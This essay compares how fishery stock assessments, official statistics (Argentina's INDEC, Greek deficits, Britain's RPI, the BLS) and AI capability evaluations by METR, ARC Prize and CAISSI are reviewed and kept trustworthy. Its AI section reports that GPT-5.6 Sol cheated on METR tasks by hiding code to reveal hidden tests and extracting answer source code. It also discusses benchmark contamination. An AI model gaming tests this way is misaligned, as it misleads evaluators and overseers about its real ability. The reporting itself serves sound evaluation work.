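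The results go into a stock annex, which specifies the data, the model settings and the reference points. Participants quoted in ICES's *'X' marks the stock* call it the "recipe book" for the assessment. The reviewers write a report, and the group keeps a list of unsolved problems. Once the Advisory Committee has approved the result, the expert group follows the annex each time it gives advice. It adds the new year's catches and surveys, runs the model, and changes the settings only through one of the procedures above.

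### Reviewers who arrive at the end

In the south-eastern United States, three regional fishery councils and several government agencies use a process called SouthEast Data, Assessment, and Review (SEDAR). It also has a data stage and a modelling stage, but the outside reviewers come in only after the modellers have finished. Under SEDAR's *Standard Operating Policies and Procedures* (2026), a typical panel has three reviewers from the Center for Independent Experts, which NOAA Fisheries set up in 1998, and up to two from the council responsible for the stock. According to slides on the Gulf Council's *SEDAR Process* (2024), nobody who sat on the data or assessment panel for an assessment may review it at the workshop.

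The reviewers may ask for extra model runs and minor corrections, but they may not build an alternative assessment. If they find faults that the staff cannot correct during the workshop, they must describe in writing what needs to be done. They also may not give management advice. SEDAR has a similar rule for all panel participants, who must judge data and models on scientific merit alone. The chair can ask anyone who insists on discussing what the results would mean for regulations to leave. The commissioners who reviewed the US price index had no such restriction, and published what their estimate would mean for the national debt.

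At ICES, outside experts can influence the model while there is still time to change it, but they then review a model they helped to make. SEDAR's reviewers are more detached, but this makes rejecting a model more awkward and wasteful, because others have already spent months on it. Neither group makes the final decision. An ICES committee approves its benchmarks, and in SEDAR the agency that leads the assessment decides whether to adopt a recommendation. That agency is usually NOAA's science centre for the region, whose director also chairs SEDAR's steering committee. NOAA Fisheries also funds the programme and manages the reviewers' conflict-of-interest forms. The reviewers may well be independent-minded, but they lack the independence from the producer that an auditor with a separate budget would have.

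Money also affects the quality of the review. SEDAR allows a "desk review", in which each expert reads the report alone, when a project is late or there are no funds for a workshop. SEDAR considers this generally less desirable because reviewers cannot discuss the work with the people who did it. If a year's planned projects exceed the budget, the steering committee has to reconsider how many to run. These provisions have mattered more since NOAA dismissed several hundred employees in early 2025. Under them, a shortage of money is likely to lead to fewer assessments and less thorough reviews, while the councils still need catch limits.

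### Do reviewed assessments get better?

Scientists rarely learn the true size of a stock, even afterwards, so they judge old assessments by newer ones. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent attempt to do this. It covers 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. It makes 756 comparisons between an older assessment's estimate of spawning biomass in its final year and the most recent assessment's estimate for the same year. Analysts calculate Mohn's rho by rerunning one model with less data, whereas Edgar and colleagues compared published assessments, so the gaps they found include the effects of changes in method.

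To compare stocks of different sizes, they divided each year's biomass by the highest biomass in the stock's history. On average the older assessments put this ratio 11.5 percent too high. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. Of the old estimates, 17 percent were more than one and a half times the later figure, and 8.5 percent were more than double it. For a typical stock, two assessments gave figures for the same year that differed by a factor of 1.4, much more than the margins of error in the individual reports would suggest.

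The overestimates were worst for depleted stocks. The old reports often showed these stocks beginning to recover in the last two years they covered, but later reports showed no recovery. Edgar and colleagues call these phantom recoveries. A manager who sees a depleted stock growing has less reason to cut catches, so the error could keep the stock depleted. After correcting each stock for its own past bias, Edgar and colleagues estimate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, by their definition falling below a tenth of their historical peak, compared with 13 in the current assessments.

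In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) accept the findings and take them as evidence that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how well they recover. Their support adds little independent evidence, because Froese had already argued that common models are too optimistic, and the paper they discuss relies partly on his earlier work to make the same argument.

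The study's weak point is that it treats the latest assessment as the best available estimate. The latest assessment does deserve more trust because it uses the longest run of data, but the conference abstract *Evaluating the Consequences of Adjusting Stock Assessment Estimates of Abundance* warns that revisions do not necessarily move towards the true value. More years of surveys help scientists see how fast a year class shrank. But if they have assumed the wrong natural mortality, the estimate can still be out by a factor of two, as in the example of the 1,000 fish, no matter how many years of data they add.

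The finding about depleted stocks also needs some caution. If a hundred equally healthy stocks had assessments containing only random errors, the stocks with the lowest figures in the latest assessment would mostly have had higher figures before, and those with the highest would mostly have had lower ones. Sorting by the latest figure would therefore make it look as if old assessments had overstated the depleted stocks and understated the healthy ones, which is the pattern in the study. Edgar and colleagues tried sorting by the stock's condition five years before the final year and got much the same result, but that condition also came from the latest assessment. Correcting each stock by its own uncertain bias also spreads the estimates out, which tends to put more stocks in the lowest group, so the count of 24 collapsed stocks may well be too high. The average overestimate of 11.5 percent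 is more reliable because it does not depend on sorting.

The study cannot directly show whether benchmark workshops work, because it did not separate stocks with regular outside review from the rest. Discouragingly, Edgar and colleagues found no evidence that recent assessments were less biased than older ones, although the stocks in their sample were unusually well studied and managed. Errors were larger where the sea was warming quickly and smaller where the data series were longer. The second finding suggests that cancelling a survey would do more damage than skipping a review, though the link between series length and error was not statistically clear when they excluded data from after 2010.

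One benchmark, an ICES workshop on Icelandic cod, extended the survey data to older fish and changed the model, which lowered the estimated biomass for the latest three years. ICES's *Workshop on the re-evaluation of management plan for the Icelandic cod stock* reports that the new model overstated biomass by only about 2.4 percent in later checks. Such results show that reviewers can make an assessment more consistent, but they are weaker evidence that it is more accurate, because workshop participants often choose a model partly for its small retrospective pattern. Edgar and colleagues worry that modellers also adjust uncertain settings until the output looks as they expect. They cite an assessment of tailor, an Australian coastal fish, as one of the few whose report openly describes the adjustments needed to avoid projecting a collapse.

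### Keeping the method fixed between reviews

The strongest argument for benchmark workshops is probably that they separate new evidence from changes in method, rather than that they produce more accurate numbers. The method stays fixed in an ordinary year, so if the advised catch falls by a fifth, everyone knows that the data changed. If it falls after a benchmark, the workshop report explains which assumptions changed. Without that separation, scientists could be tempted to look harder for a reason to change the model after a bad result than after a good one, and fishers would have reason to suspect them of looking harder after a good one.

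Scheduled workshops can also make it easier for people who lose an argument about a model to accept the result, because they know they can argue again. The Boskin Commission gave critics of the price index one chance to argue and then stopped work, while ICES already lists workshops for spring 2028. However, stocks compete for places, and the Institute of Marine Research's *IMR SAR Final Report*, an outside panel's review of Norway's assessments, notes that the frequency of benchmarks varies.

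The main drawback is that scientists may keep using a method for years after finding a fault in it. In the example above, a fleet could go on catching a third too much until the next workshop. Agencies have developed several workarounds, none entirely satisfactory.

In the north-eastern United States, NOAA's scientists correct the result without changing the model. If rho is large enough, they divide the biomass by one plus rho, as in the example, before working out the catch. ICES follows different guidelines, and the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), which coordinates fishing rules among the US east coast states, found that the two sets gave opposite advice about some of its stocks. In response, ASMFC's *Retrospective Pattern Advice Document* (2024) sets out a series of yes-or-no questions for deciding whether to adjust. The questions leave room for judgement. In one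 worked example, a species has a rho of 0.203, which the document treats as within the limit of 0.20. The questions still lead to a recommendation to adjust, because the error is in the dangerous direction and an earlier estimate had proved too high, but the analysts may decide otherwise if they give their reasons.

Legault (2020), in *Rose vs. Rho*, compares dividing by rho with building several models that change the catch history or natural mortality until the pattern disappears, then averaging them. Neither method identifies the cause of the pattern. Dividing by rho is quick but leaves a sudden break between the last estimate and those before it. Building and averaging several models takes a lot of time and expert judgement, and can produce widely different histories of the same stock.

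A third option is to agree on a replacement method in advance. In 2022 ICES reviewed the assessments of three Faroese stocks outside the normal cycle and improved their retrospective patterns. ICES's *Interbenchmark protocol on Faroese demersal stocks (IBPFAR 2022)* (2022) also establishes a simpler method for each stock that needs less data. If new data produce a large rho again and the earlier estimates fall outside the model's margin of error, the scientists can use the simpler method for that year's advice. Because that method has already been reviewed, they don't need to choose one while governments are waiting to set the catch.

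## Independence of the producer and indicators that lost trust

A method agreed in advance helps only if the producer can keep applying it when a government dislikes the result. Governments in Argentina, Greece, Britain and the United States have all interfered, with very different effects on the numbers.

### Who decides the method, the date and the staff

A statistics producer has professional independence if it chooses its own methods, sets its release dates and decides what to publish. It also needs rules on appointment and dismissal, because a government that cannot control the methods may still be able to replace the statistician. Professional independence is narrower than full autonomy, since a legislature can still set the budget and decide which statistics the country needs.

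The closest thing to a global rule is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014). Under Principle 2, statistical agencies decide on their methods "according to strictly professional considerations". Principle 4 entitles them to comment on misuse of their figures, and the preamble calls professional independence crucial. European statisticians drew up the principles in 1991 for countries that were leaving central planning and needed reliable data, according to *Principles of official statistics*, a page from Bosnia and Herzegovina's statistics agency (BHAS).

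The UN text has no rule on release dates or on who may appoint or dismiss a chief statistician. The EU's code of practice, first issued in 2005, goes further by giving the head of each statistics office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases.

An indicator is unlikely to keep passing the four tests for being settled unless its producer is independent, although independence is not itself one of the tests. A minister who can replace the statisticians can get a different number without changing the written method.

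### Argentina's missing inflation

Argentina's inflation reached 12.3 percent in 2005. During 2006 the government pressed the national statistics institute, INDEC, to reveal which shops its price collectors visited and to give less weight to items whose prices were rising quickly. It also wanted INDEC to use official controlled prices for goods that were out of stock. In February 2007 the government dismissed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index team, and replaced her with Beatriz Paglieri, an assistant to the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, record that monthly inflation fell from 1.1 percent in January to 0.4 percent in February, equivalent to a fall from about 14 to 5 percent a year.

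INDEC stopped publishing several of the component series and announced changes of method without ever disclosing what they were. Its staff told the public what had happened, but they could not show how large the error was. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, measured it using prices that his software recorded every day from October 2007 to March 2011 on supermarket websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. He combined the prices into an index for each country, using official spending weights where he could, and compared it with the official figures for the same kinds of goods. In Chile the online index rose by 3.0 percent a year and the official one by 3.2. The figures were 27.4 and 29.4 in Venezuela, and 20.1 and 8.4 in Argentina.

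The four other countries make this convincing, since a fault in the method should have appeared there too. Cavallo also repeated the comparison with a second Argentine supermarket, then with only goods under price controls, and then with the official basket of 45 basic foods. The cost of that basket rose by 91 percent online and by 31 percent in the official series. An index built from a third of the online inflation rate closely resembled the official one, so he suspects that officials altered the totals at the last stage of the calculation, which only a handful of people saw. The official prices also affected other statistics, such as the poverty rate, which in early 2011 was 9.9 percent officially and 25.9 percent with Cavallo's prices.

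The government fined private economists 500,000 pesos for refusing to hand over their methods, and later threatened them with prosecution. A judge rejected the fines. Opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, began to publish an average of the private estimates. The government saved some money on its inflation-linked bonds, but it owed much of that debt to its own pension funds, and it had to pay much higher interest on new borrowing. It did not seem to believe its own index either, since it raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012.

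The public had also learned to adjust official inflation figures upward. In an experiment in December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues gave people different inflation figures and asked what they thought inflation was. An official figure of 10 percent changed their answers about as much as an unofficial figure of 20 percent.

The IMF requires its members to supply accurate data. It found Argentina in breach in July 2011 and issued a declaration of censure on 1 February 2013, the first in its history. It gave the government until that September to fix its price and GDP figures (IMF 2013), and later extended the deadline. A new price index in early 2014 matched the private estimates at first but diverged from them within months.

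Real repair began when a new government took office in December 2015. It suspended the index, brought Bevacqua back, and dismissed her again two months later. INDEC resumed publication in June 2016. The IMF (2016) lifted the censure on 9 November, nearly ten years after the first false figure.

The index had failed three of the four tests, and only its written definition was still intact. Nobody outside could repeat the calculation, a minister's order had replaced the procedure for changing it, and the government itself used other numbers when it set wages. A court gave Moreno a suspended three-year sentence over the index in 2024, but appeal judges ruled in July 2026 that the time limit for prosecuting him might have expired (Cappiello 2026, *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno*). La Nación's *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena* reports that the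 trial court must now decide whether it had.

INDEC regained its credibility but gained little legal protection. In February 2026 it was due to replace its 2004 spending weights with ones from a 2017–18 survey. Days before the first release using the new weights, its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned and the economy minister postponed the change until inflation had fallen further. MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) notes that the new weights give more importance to services, including utilities and transport, whose prices had been rising quickly. The minister insisted that they would barely change the result.

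According to Ámbito's *INDEC*, a government spokesman accepted in September that the index needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was approaching. The published figure follows a public method, and nobody has shown that it is false this time. But the government, not the producer, is deciding when that method may change, and it has given political reasons.

### Greek deficits and the man who corrected them

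A government's deficit affects its standing with lenders and, in the EU, determines whether it breaks the 3 percent limit. Until 2010 the Greek statistics office was part of the finance ministry, and it relied on that ministry and other public bodies for most of its data on government spending.

Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a budget deficit of less than 2 percent of GDP for 1999. In 2004 a newly elected government reviewed the accounts, and Eurostat raised the 1999 figure to 3.4 percent. The old figures had left out much military spending and overstated the social security surplus. Eurostat attached formal reservations to Greek data five times over the next few years, but it had no right to audit the ministries that supplied them. The Commission had asked for stronger powers, but member governments refused.

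After another change of government in October 2009, Greece raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 percent of GDP. A Commission report in January 2010 blamed political pressure and deliberate misreporting as well as poor methods. The final figure, in November 2010, was 15.4 percent. The increase included unpaid hospital bills and the losses of state companies that the accounts had treated as outside government. Statisticians also raised the public debt to include a loan disguised as a currency swap. The European accounting rules had defined the deficit clearly throughout, but people outside the Greek administration could not repeat the calculation because they could not see the hospitals' bills.

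The November figure came from a new statistical authority that answered to parliament. Its head, Andreas Georgiou, was a Greek economist who had spent two decades at the IMF. Eurostat accepted that figure and all his later ones without reservation. In 2011 a member of the authority's board accused him of inflating the deficit to justify austerity, and in 2013 prosecutors charged him with a felony that had allegedly cost the country €171 billion. Courts dropped and revived the charge several times before dropping it for good in 2019.

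In a separate case, a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence in 2017 for sending the 2010 figures to Eurostat without letting the board vote on them. Greek law arguably left the board's role unclear, but the EU code let the head of the office decide. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair hearing, because its supreme court did not explain why it refused to refer the matter to the EU's court.

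The EU strengthened its rules after the misreporting. Since 2010 Eurostat has been able to inspect the underlying public accounts, and since 2011 the EU has been able to fine a country that misreports its deficit. In 2015 it fined Spain nearly €19 million because the Valencia region had concealed health spending. Neither reform stopped Greece from prosecuting Georgiou for years over numbers that Eurostat considered correct.

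### Why Britain still publishes the Retail Prices Index

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) is publicly known to overstate inflation because, for some goods, it uses the averaging method that turned unchanged apple prices into 12.5 percent inflation. The overstatement is larger when individual price changes vary more, so it grew in 2010, when statisticians began to collect a wider range of clothing prices. After that, the formula added about 0.9 percentage points a year to measured inflation, up from about 0.5.

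In January 2013 the National Statistician, Jil Matheson, concluded that the formula used in the Retail Prices Index did not meet international standards, but she left it unchanged because users wanted a continuous series. Two months later the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, withdrew the index's "National Statistic" quality mark.

The law limits the producer's freedom to correct the index. Since 2007 the Authority has had to ask the Bank of England whether a proposed change is fundamental and would harm the holders of certain government bonds. If the Bank says yes, the change needs the finance minister's consent. In 2019 the Authority proposed to replace the RPI's methods with those of a better index, but the government refused to allow this before 2030, when the last of those bonds matures. The pension schemes of BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer went to court to stop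 the 2030 change and lost in 2022.

The bondholders had a reasonable point, since they had paid prices that reflected the flawed formula. But a payment that rises 0.9 points a year too fast is nearly a fifth too large after twenty years, and those paying have included taxpayers, rail passengers and student borrowers. In 2011 the government moved benefits and public pensions to the lower consumer prices index but kept charging students interest based on the RPI. A House of Lords committee called this "index shopping".

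The BLS made a similar correction in 1999, although pensions depended on its index. No minister could veto the change, and few investors had money at stake because the US Treasury had only begun selling inflation-linked bonds in 1997, whereas Britain had been selling them since 1981. An error in an index is probably easiest to correct early, before many people have bought assets or signed contracts that depend on it.

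The RPI is an awkward case for the four tests because it formally passes most of what they require. Its definition and method are public, and the law sets out how to change the index. But that procedure has blocked a correction the producer wanted, and officials have stopped using the index where it would cost them most.

### A dismissal in Washington

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed that somebody had manipulated the figures. He offered no evidence (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The BLS routinely revises its estimates because it publishes the first ones before many employers have answered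 the survey. Former commissioners and economists of different political views disputed the accusation (Smith, *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*). Commissioners have four-year terms, but the law allows the president to remove them early.

Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a public critic of the BLS from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The White House withdrew the nomination when some Republican senators opposed it. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, who had worked in the bureau's price research division since 2015, and the Senate confirmed him on 7 August by 51 to 47. A career official ran the agency in the meantime.

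The published figures show no sign of interference. In September 2025 the bureau announced that its count of jobs for the previous March had probably been about 900,000 too high, which was unwelcome news for the president. It has since reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

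The agency has clearly become weaker, however. The administration had already disbanded the agency's outside advisory committees, including the academic panel that came closest to the standing review the Boskin Commission wanted. Many experienced staff left in the government-wide cuts of 2025, and more than a third of senior posts were empty at the start of 2026. Lack of money forced the BLS to collect fewer consumer prices and to drop about 350 producer price indices. In some months of 2025, its staff filled in about a third of the missing consumer prices from less similar goods or from other places, a much larger share than usual.

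The 43-day shutdown that autumn did more direct damage, and probably distorted the price index more than any political appointee has. The government recalled staff only to finish the September index, and nobody collected most of the October prices. The BLS could not publish monthly inflation rates for October or November, or an unemployment rate for October, which had never happened before. Several private economists thought its method of filling the gap in effect treated rents as unchanged in October. If so, the published annual rate was too low until staff surveyed the same homes again six months later.

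The consumer price index still passes the four tests, although the second is weaker when more of the prices are estimates. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research. That fits what the BLS did with geometric means in the 1990s, but it is only one person's promise about future changes. The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani she feared the plan would include statisticians, whose numbers affect policy but who do not make it.

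### How outsiders found out, and how long repair took

Private price indices worked well in Argentina partly because the falsification was so large, averaging about 0.84 percentage points a month. They would be much less useful against a small falsification. Cavallo's online index for Venezuela differed from the official one by two percentage points a year, and he reasonably treated the two as matching. An official who understated American inflation by half a point a year could probably go undetected for some time, because the difference would be smaller than that gap.

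Bond investors quickly marked down Argentina's inflation-linked bonds in 2007, after INDEC's staff had gone public. But even after Greece's figures were revised in 2004, investors lent to its government for years at interest rates barely above Germany's, and they reacted strongly only when it admitted the true deficit. Economists who tested EU governments' data in 2011 found that the digits in Greece's figures departed furthest from the pattern that honest accounts usually show, but by then the problem was widely known. Eurostat's officials had found real errors on earlier visits, but they relied on the ministries they were checking to provide the documents.

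In Argentina, insiders were the first to notice the falsified figures, and in Greece, new governments revealed misreporting in 2004 and 2009. Job protection for ordinary statisticians is therefore more important than it may seem. If officials can easily dismiss them, a small falsification is easier to order and less likely to be discovered.

An indicator can become unsettled in a few weeks, as Argentina's did in February 2007. Once governments wanted correct figures, repairing the calculation took less than a year in Argentina and about thirteen months in Greece. Politics had delayed the repair for about nine years in Argentina and, counting from the 2004 review, five in Greece. Britain will have waited seventeen years from the National Statistician's finding to the correction in 2030. In May 2026 the BLS held open meetings with outside economists about the gaps left by the shutdown, but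 nobody can now collect the missing October prices.

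## How AI capability is measured and where the measurements disagree

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

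Research groups, AI companies and a few government institutes publish their own measurements of AI capability, but no statistics office does. Most evaluators collect tasks and put the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They adjust the set-up to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, then grade the attempts and combine the grades into one number. Evaluators disagree about how to do each step.

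### How METR turns tasks into hours

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. To estimate these times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Staff try a new model on a few practice tasks, choose a harness and fix any faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

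The results go into a formula for the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on half of 8-hour tasks, 80 percent of 2-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. These rates are averages, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

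In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. Its software had penalized large values of β, which made the fitted curves too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve reaches 50 percent near the edge of the data, and a shallower curve reaches it at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less.

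METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a post that followed the correction, shows that a model's 50 percent time horizon can fall when its results improve. The post replaced every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. A few strange failures on easy tasks had flattened the original fitted curve, and without them the curve fell more steeply.

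The post's author thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, often changing the result by a factor of two in either direction. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were at least 8 hours long, but it had timed people on only 5 of those. Staff estimated the rest, and about a fifth of such estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of four. METR has likely overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest estimates, which would make the best models look better than they are. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an earlier version of the suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, the range that the leading models of 2025 had reached.

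By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds some tasks that would take people far longer and others that need judgement. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and found useless, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

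### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with what it calls a Provider Adapter harness.

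The two scores differ mostly because the harnesses handle memory differently. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The scores also come from different reasoning effort settings. At the maximum setting, the adapter scored 98.6 percent and cost $17,332 to run, compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness. Lowering the effort to medium cut the Standard score to 38.6 percent but barely changed the adapter's.

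Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher figure to the software and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports other critics' complaint that rival developers could not use the adapter. Constantin's headline goes too far. A human player also remembers why she made her last move, so it isn't obvious that removing a model's earlier reasoning makes the test fairer.

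The right score depends on the question. Comparing models from different companies requires a common harness. The higher score is more useful to an official who wants to know what the model can do for a capable user, because that user will have the extra memory too. OpenAI has since released further versions, and Zvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, his newsletter of 4 December.

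Smaller testing choices also affect scores. In summer 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until that autumn), tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For the maths questions it used a prompt written by Z.ai, which contained no mathematics and only told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt, according to CAISSI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre also switched off some safeguards on the American models it used for comparison, since a refusal would otherwise count as a lack of ability, so their scores describe versions that the public cannot use.

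### Deciding what counts as a correct answer

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same harness.

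METR normally marks runs in which the model takes a shortcut as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40. That may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting the runs as successes gives more than 270 hours, but this credits the model with programming ability that it has not shown. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The interval is then 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR has found that time horizons double about every four months, so going from 11.3 hours to 270 would normally take the industry about a year and a half.

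Faulty tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding ability, asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and checks each fix with hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the benchmark, reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those 138, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

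A model that had never seen the answers should therefore find it hard to score much above 84 percent, unless its fixes happened to match what the faulty tests expected. In July CAISSI measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 89.6 percent. The comparison is rough because CAISSI counts the share of tests passed, but the score is a reason to suspect that the model had memorised some answers. CAISSI kept using the benchmark as one of several after OpenAI's audit. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

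Epoch AI had similar trouble with its own FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. It found errors in 42 percent of the problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the new version, which left almost no room to measure further improvement on that tier. Price statisticians also deal with errors, but a price index has no maximum score, so they have never had to replace a basket of goods for that reason.

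Evaluators usually try to prevent contamination, the leaking of test material into a model's training data, by keeping their tasks private. About 85 percent of METR's suite is private. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, to a little over 7 hours. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model generally does well on such tasks, so this may be a real strength. METR has so few long tasks that it can't easily tell whether contamination or ability explains the result.

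### How far behind are the open models?

Governments want to know how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and its release can't be undone. The gap is therefore roughly the time officials have to prepare for a new capability before it becomes permanently available to anyone. In 2026 evaluators gave several estimates of this gap.

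| Producer | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| CAISSI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 |
| CAISSI, July | GLM-5.2, in all the fields tested | about 6 |
| CAISSI, July | GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks only | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | Open models in general | about 4 |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |

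UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. The figures for GLM-5.2 are based on release dates. Z.ai released the model in June 2026. CAISI found it similar overall to a model OpenAI released in December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to a model Anthropic released in February 2026.

CAISSI and DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made V4 Pro, disagree most, even though they tested the same model. This is probably partly because developers report the tests on which their models do well. CAISSI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two private sets of tasks. On one of these, which involves translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of science questions, they scored 90 and 96. Contamination could explain why the gap is wider on the private test, but so could that test's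 difficulty, since most strong models now get nearly all the science questions right.

To combine the nine benchmarks, CAISSI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty, and nobody knows either in advance. A computer finds the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits the whole table of passes and failures, so a task counts as hard if most models fail it, and a model counts as able if it does well once the difficulty of its tasks is allowed for. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. CAISSI's May chart drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

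CAISSI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. To turn the gap into months, CAISSI looks for the date when American models reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability, which was the release of GPT-5 eight months earlier. The lag therefore also depends on how fast the leading models improve, and the same gap in ability becomes a shorter lag if they improve faster.

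The formula gives each model a single ability score for all subjects, which hides how its ability varies between them. GLM-5.2, for example, was closer to the leaders on cyber tasks than overall. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, but a different weighting would be just as defensible and would give a different lag.

Epoch AI's figure instead covers open models as a group, from any country, on an index that Epoch builds from many benchmarks with a similar statistical model. UK AISI's figure covers particular models in one field that matters for national security. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which is consistent with CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and mildly reassuring. The 8-month and 4-month estimates may both be accurate for what they measure. Nobody seems to have put the lag estimates on the same basis, as statisticians did with the rival cost-of-living indices of the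 1920s. That would mean running the same models on the same tasks, weighted the same way.

All these estimates also leave out models that developers have not released. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR found several such models at Anthropic in the autumn. The lag behind the leading laboratories' internal models must therefore be longer than the published figures.

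### Do the scores measure anything definite?

Some researchers think the disagreements have a more basic cause than differences in harnesses and weights. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI evaluators tend to go straight from a broad idea, such as "reasoning", to a benchmark. Social scientists have learned to define the idea precisely enough to test before they design an instrument and collect scores. Without that definition, nobody can check whether a benchmark measures the intended idea.

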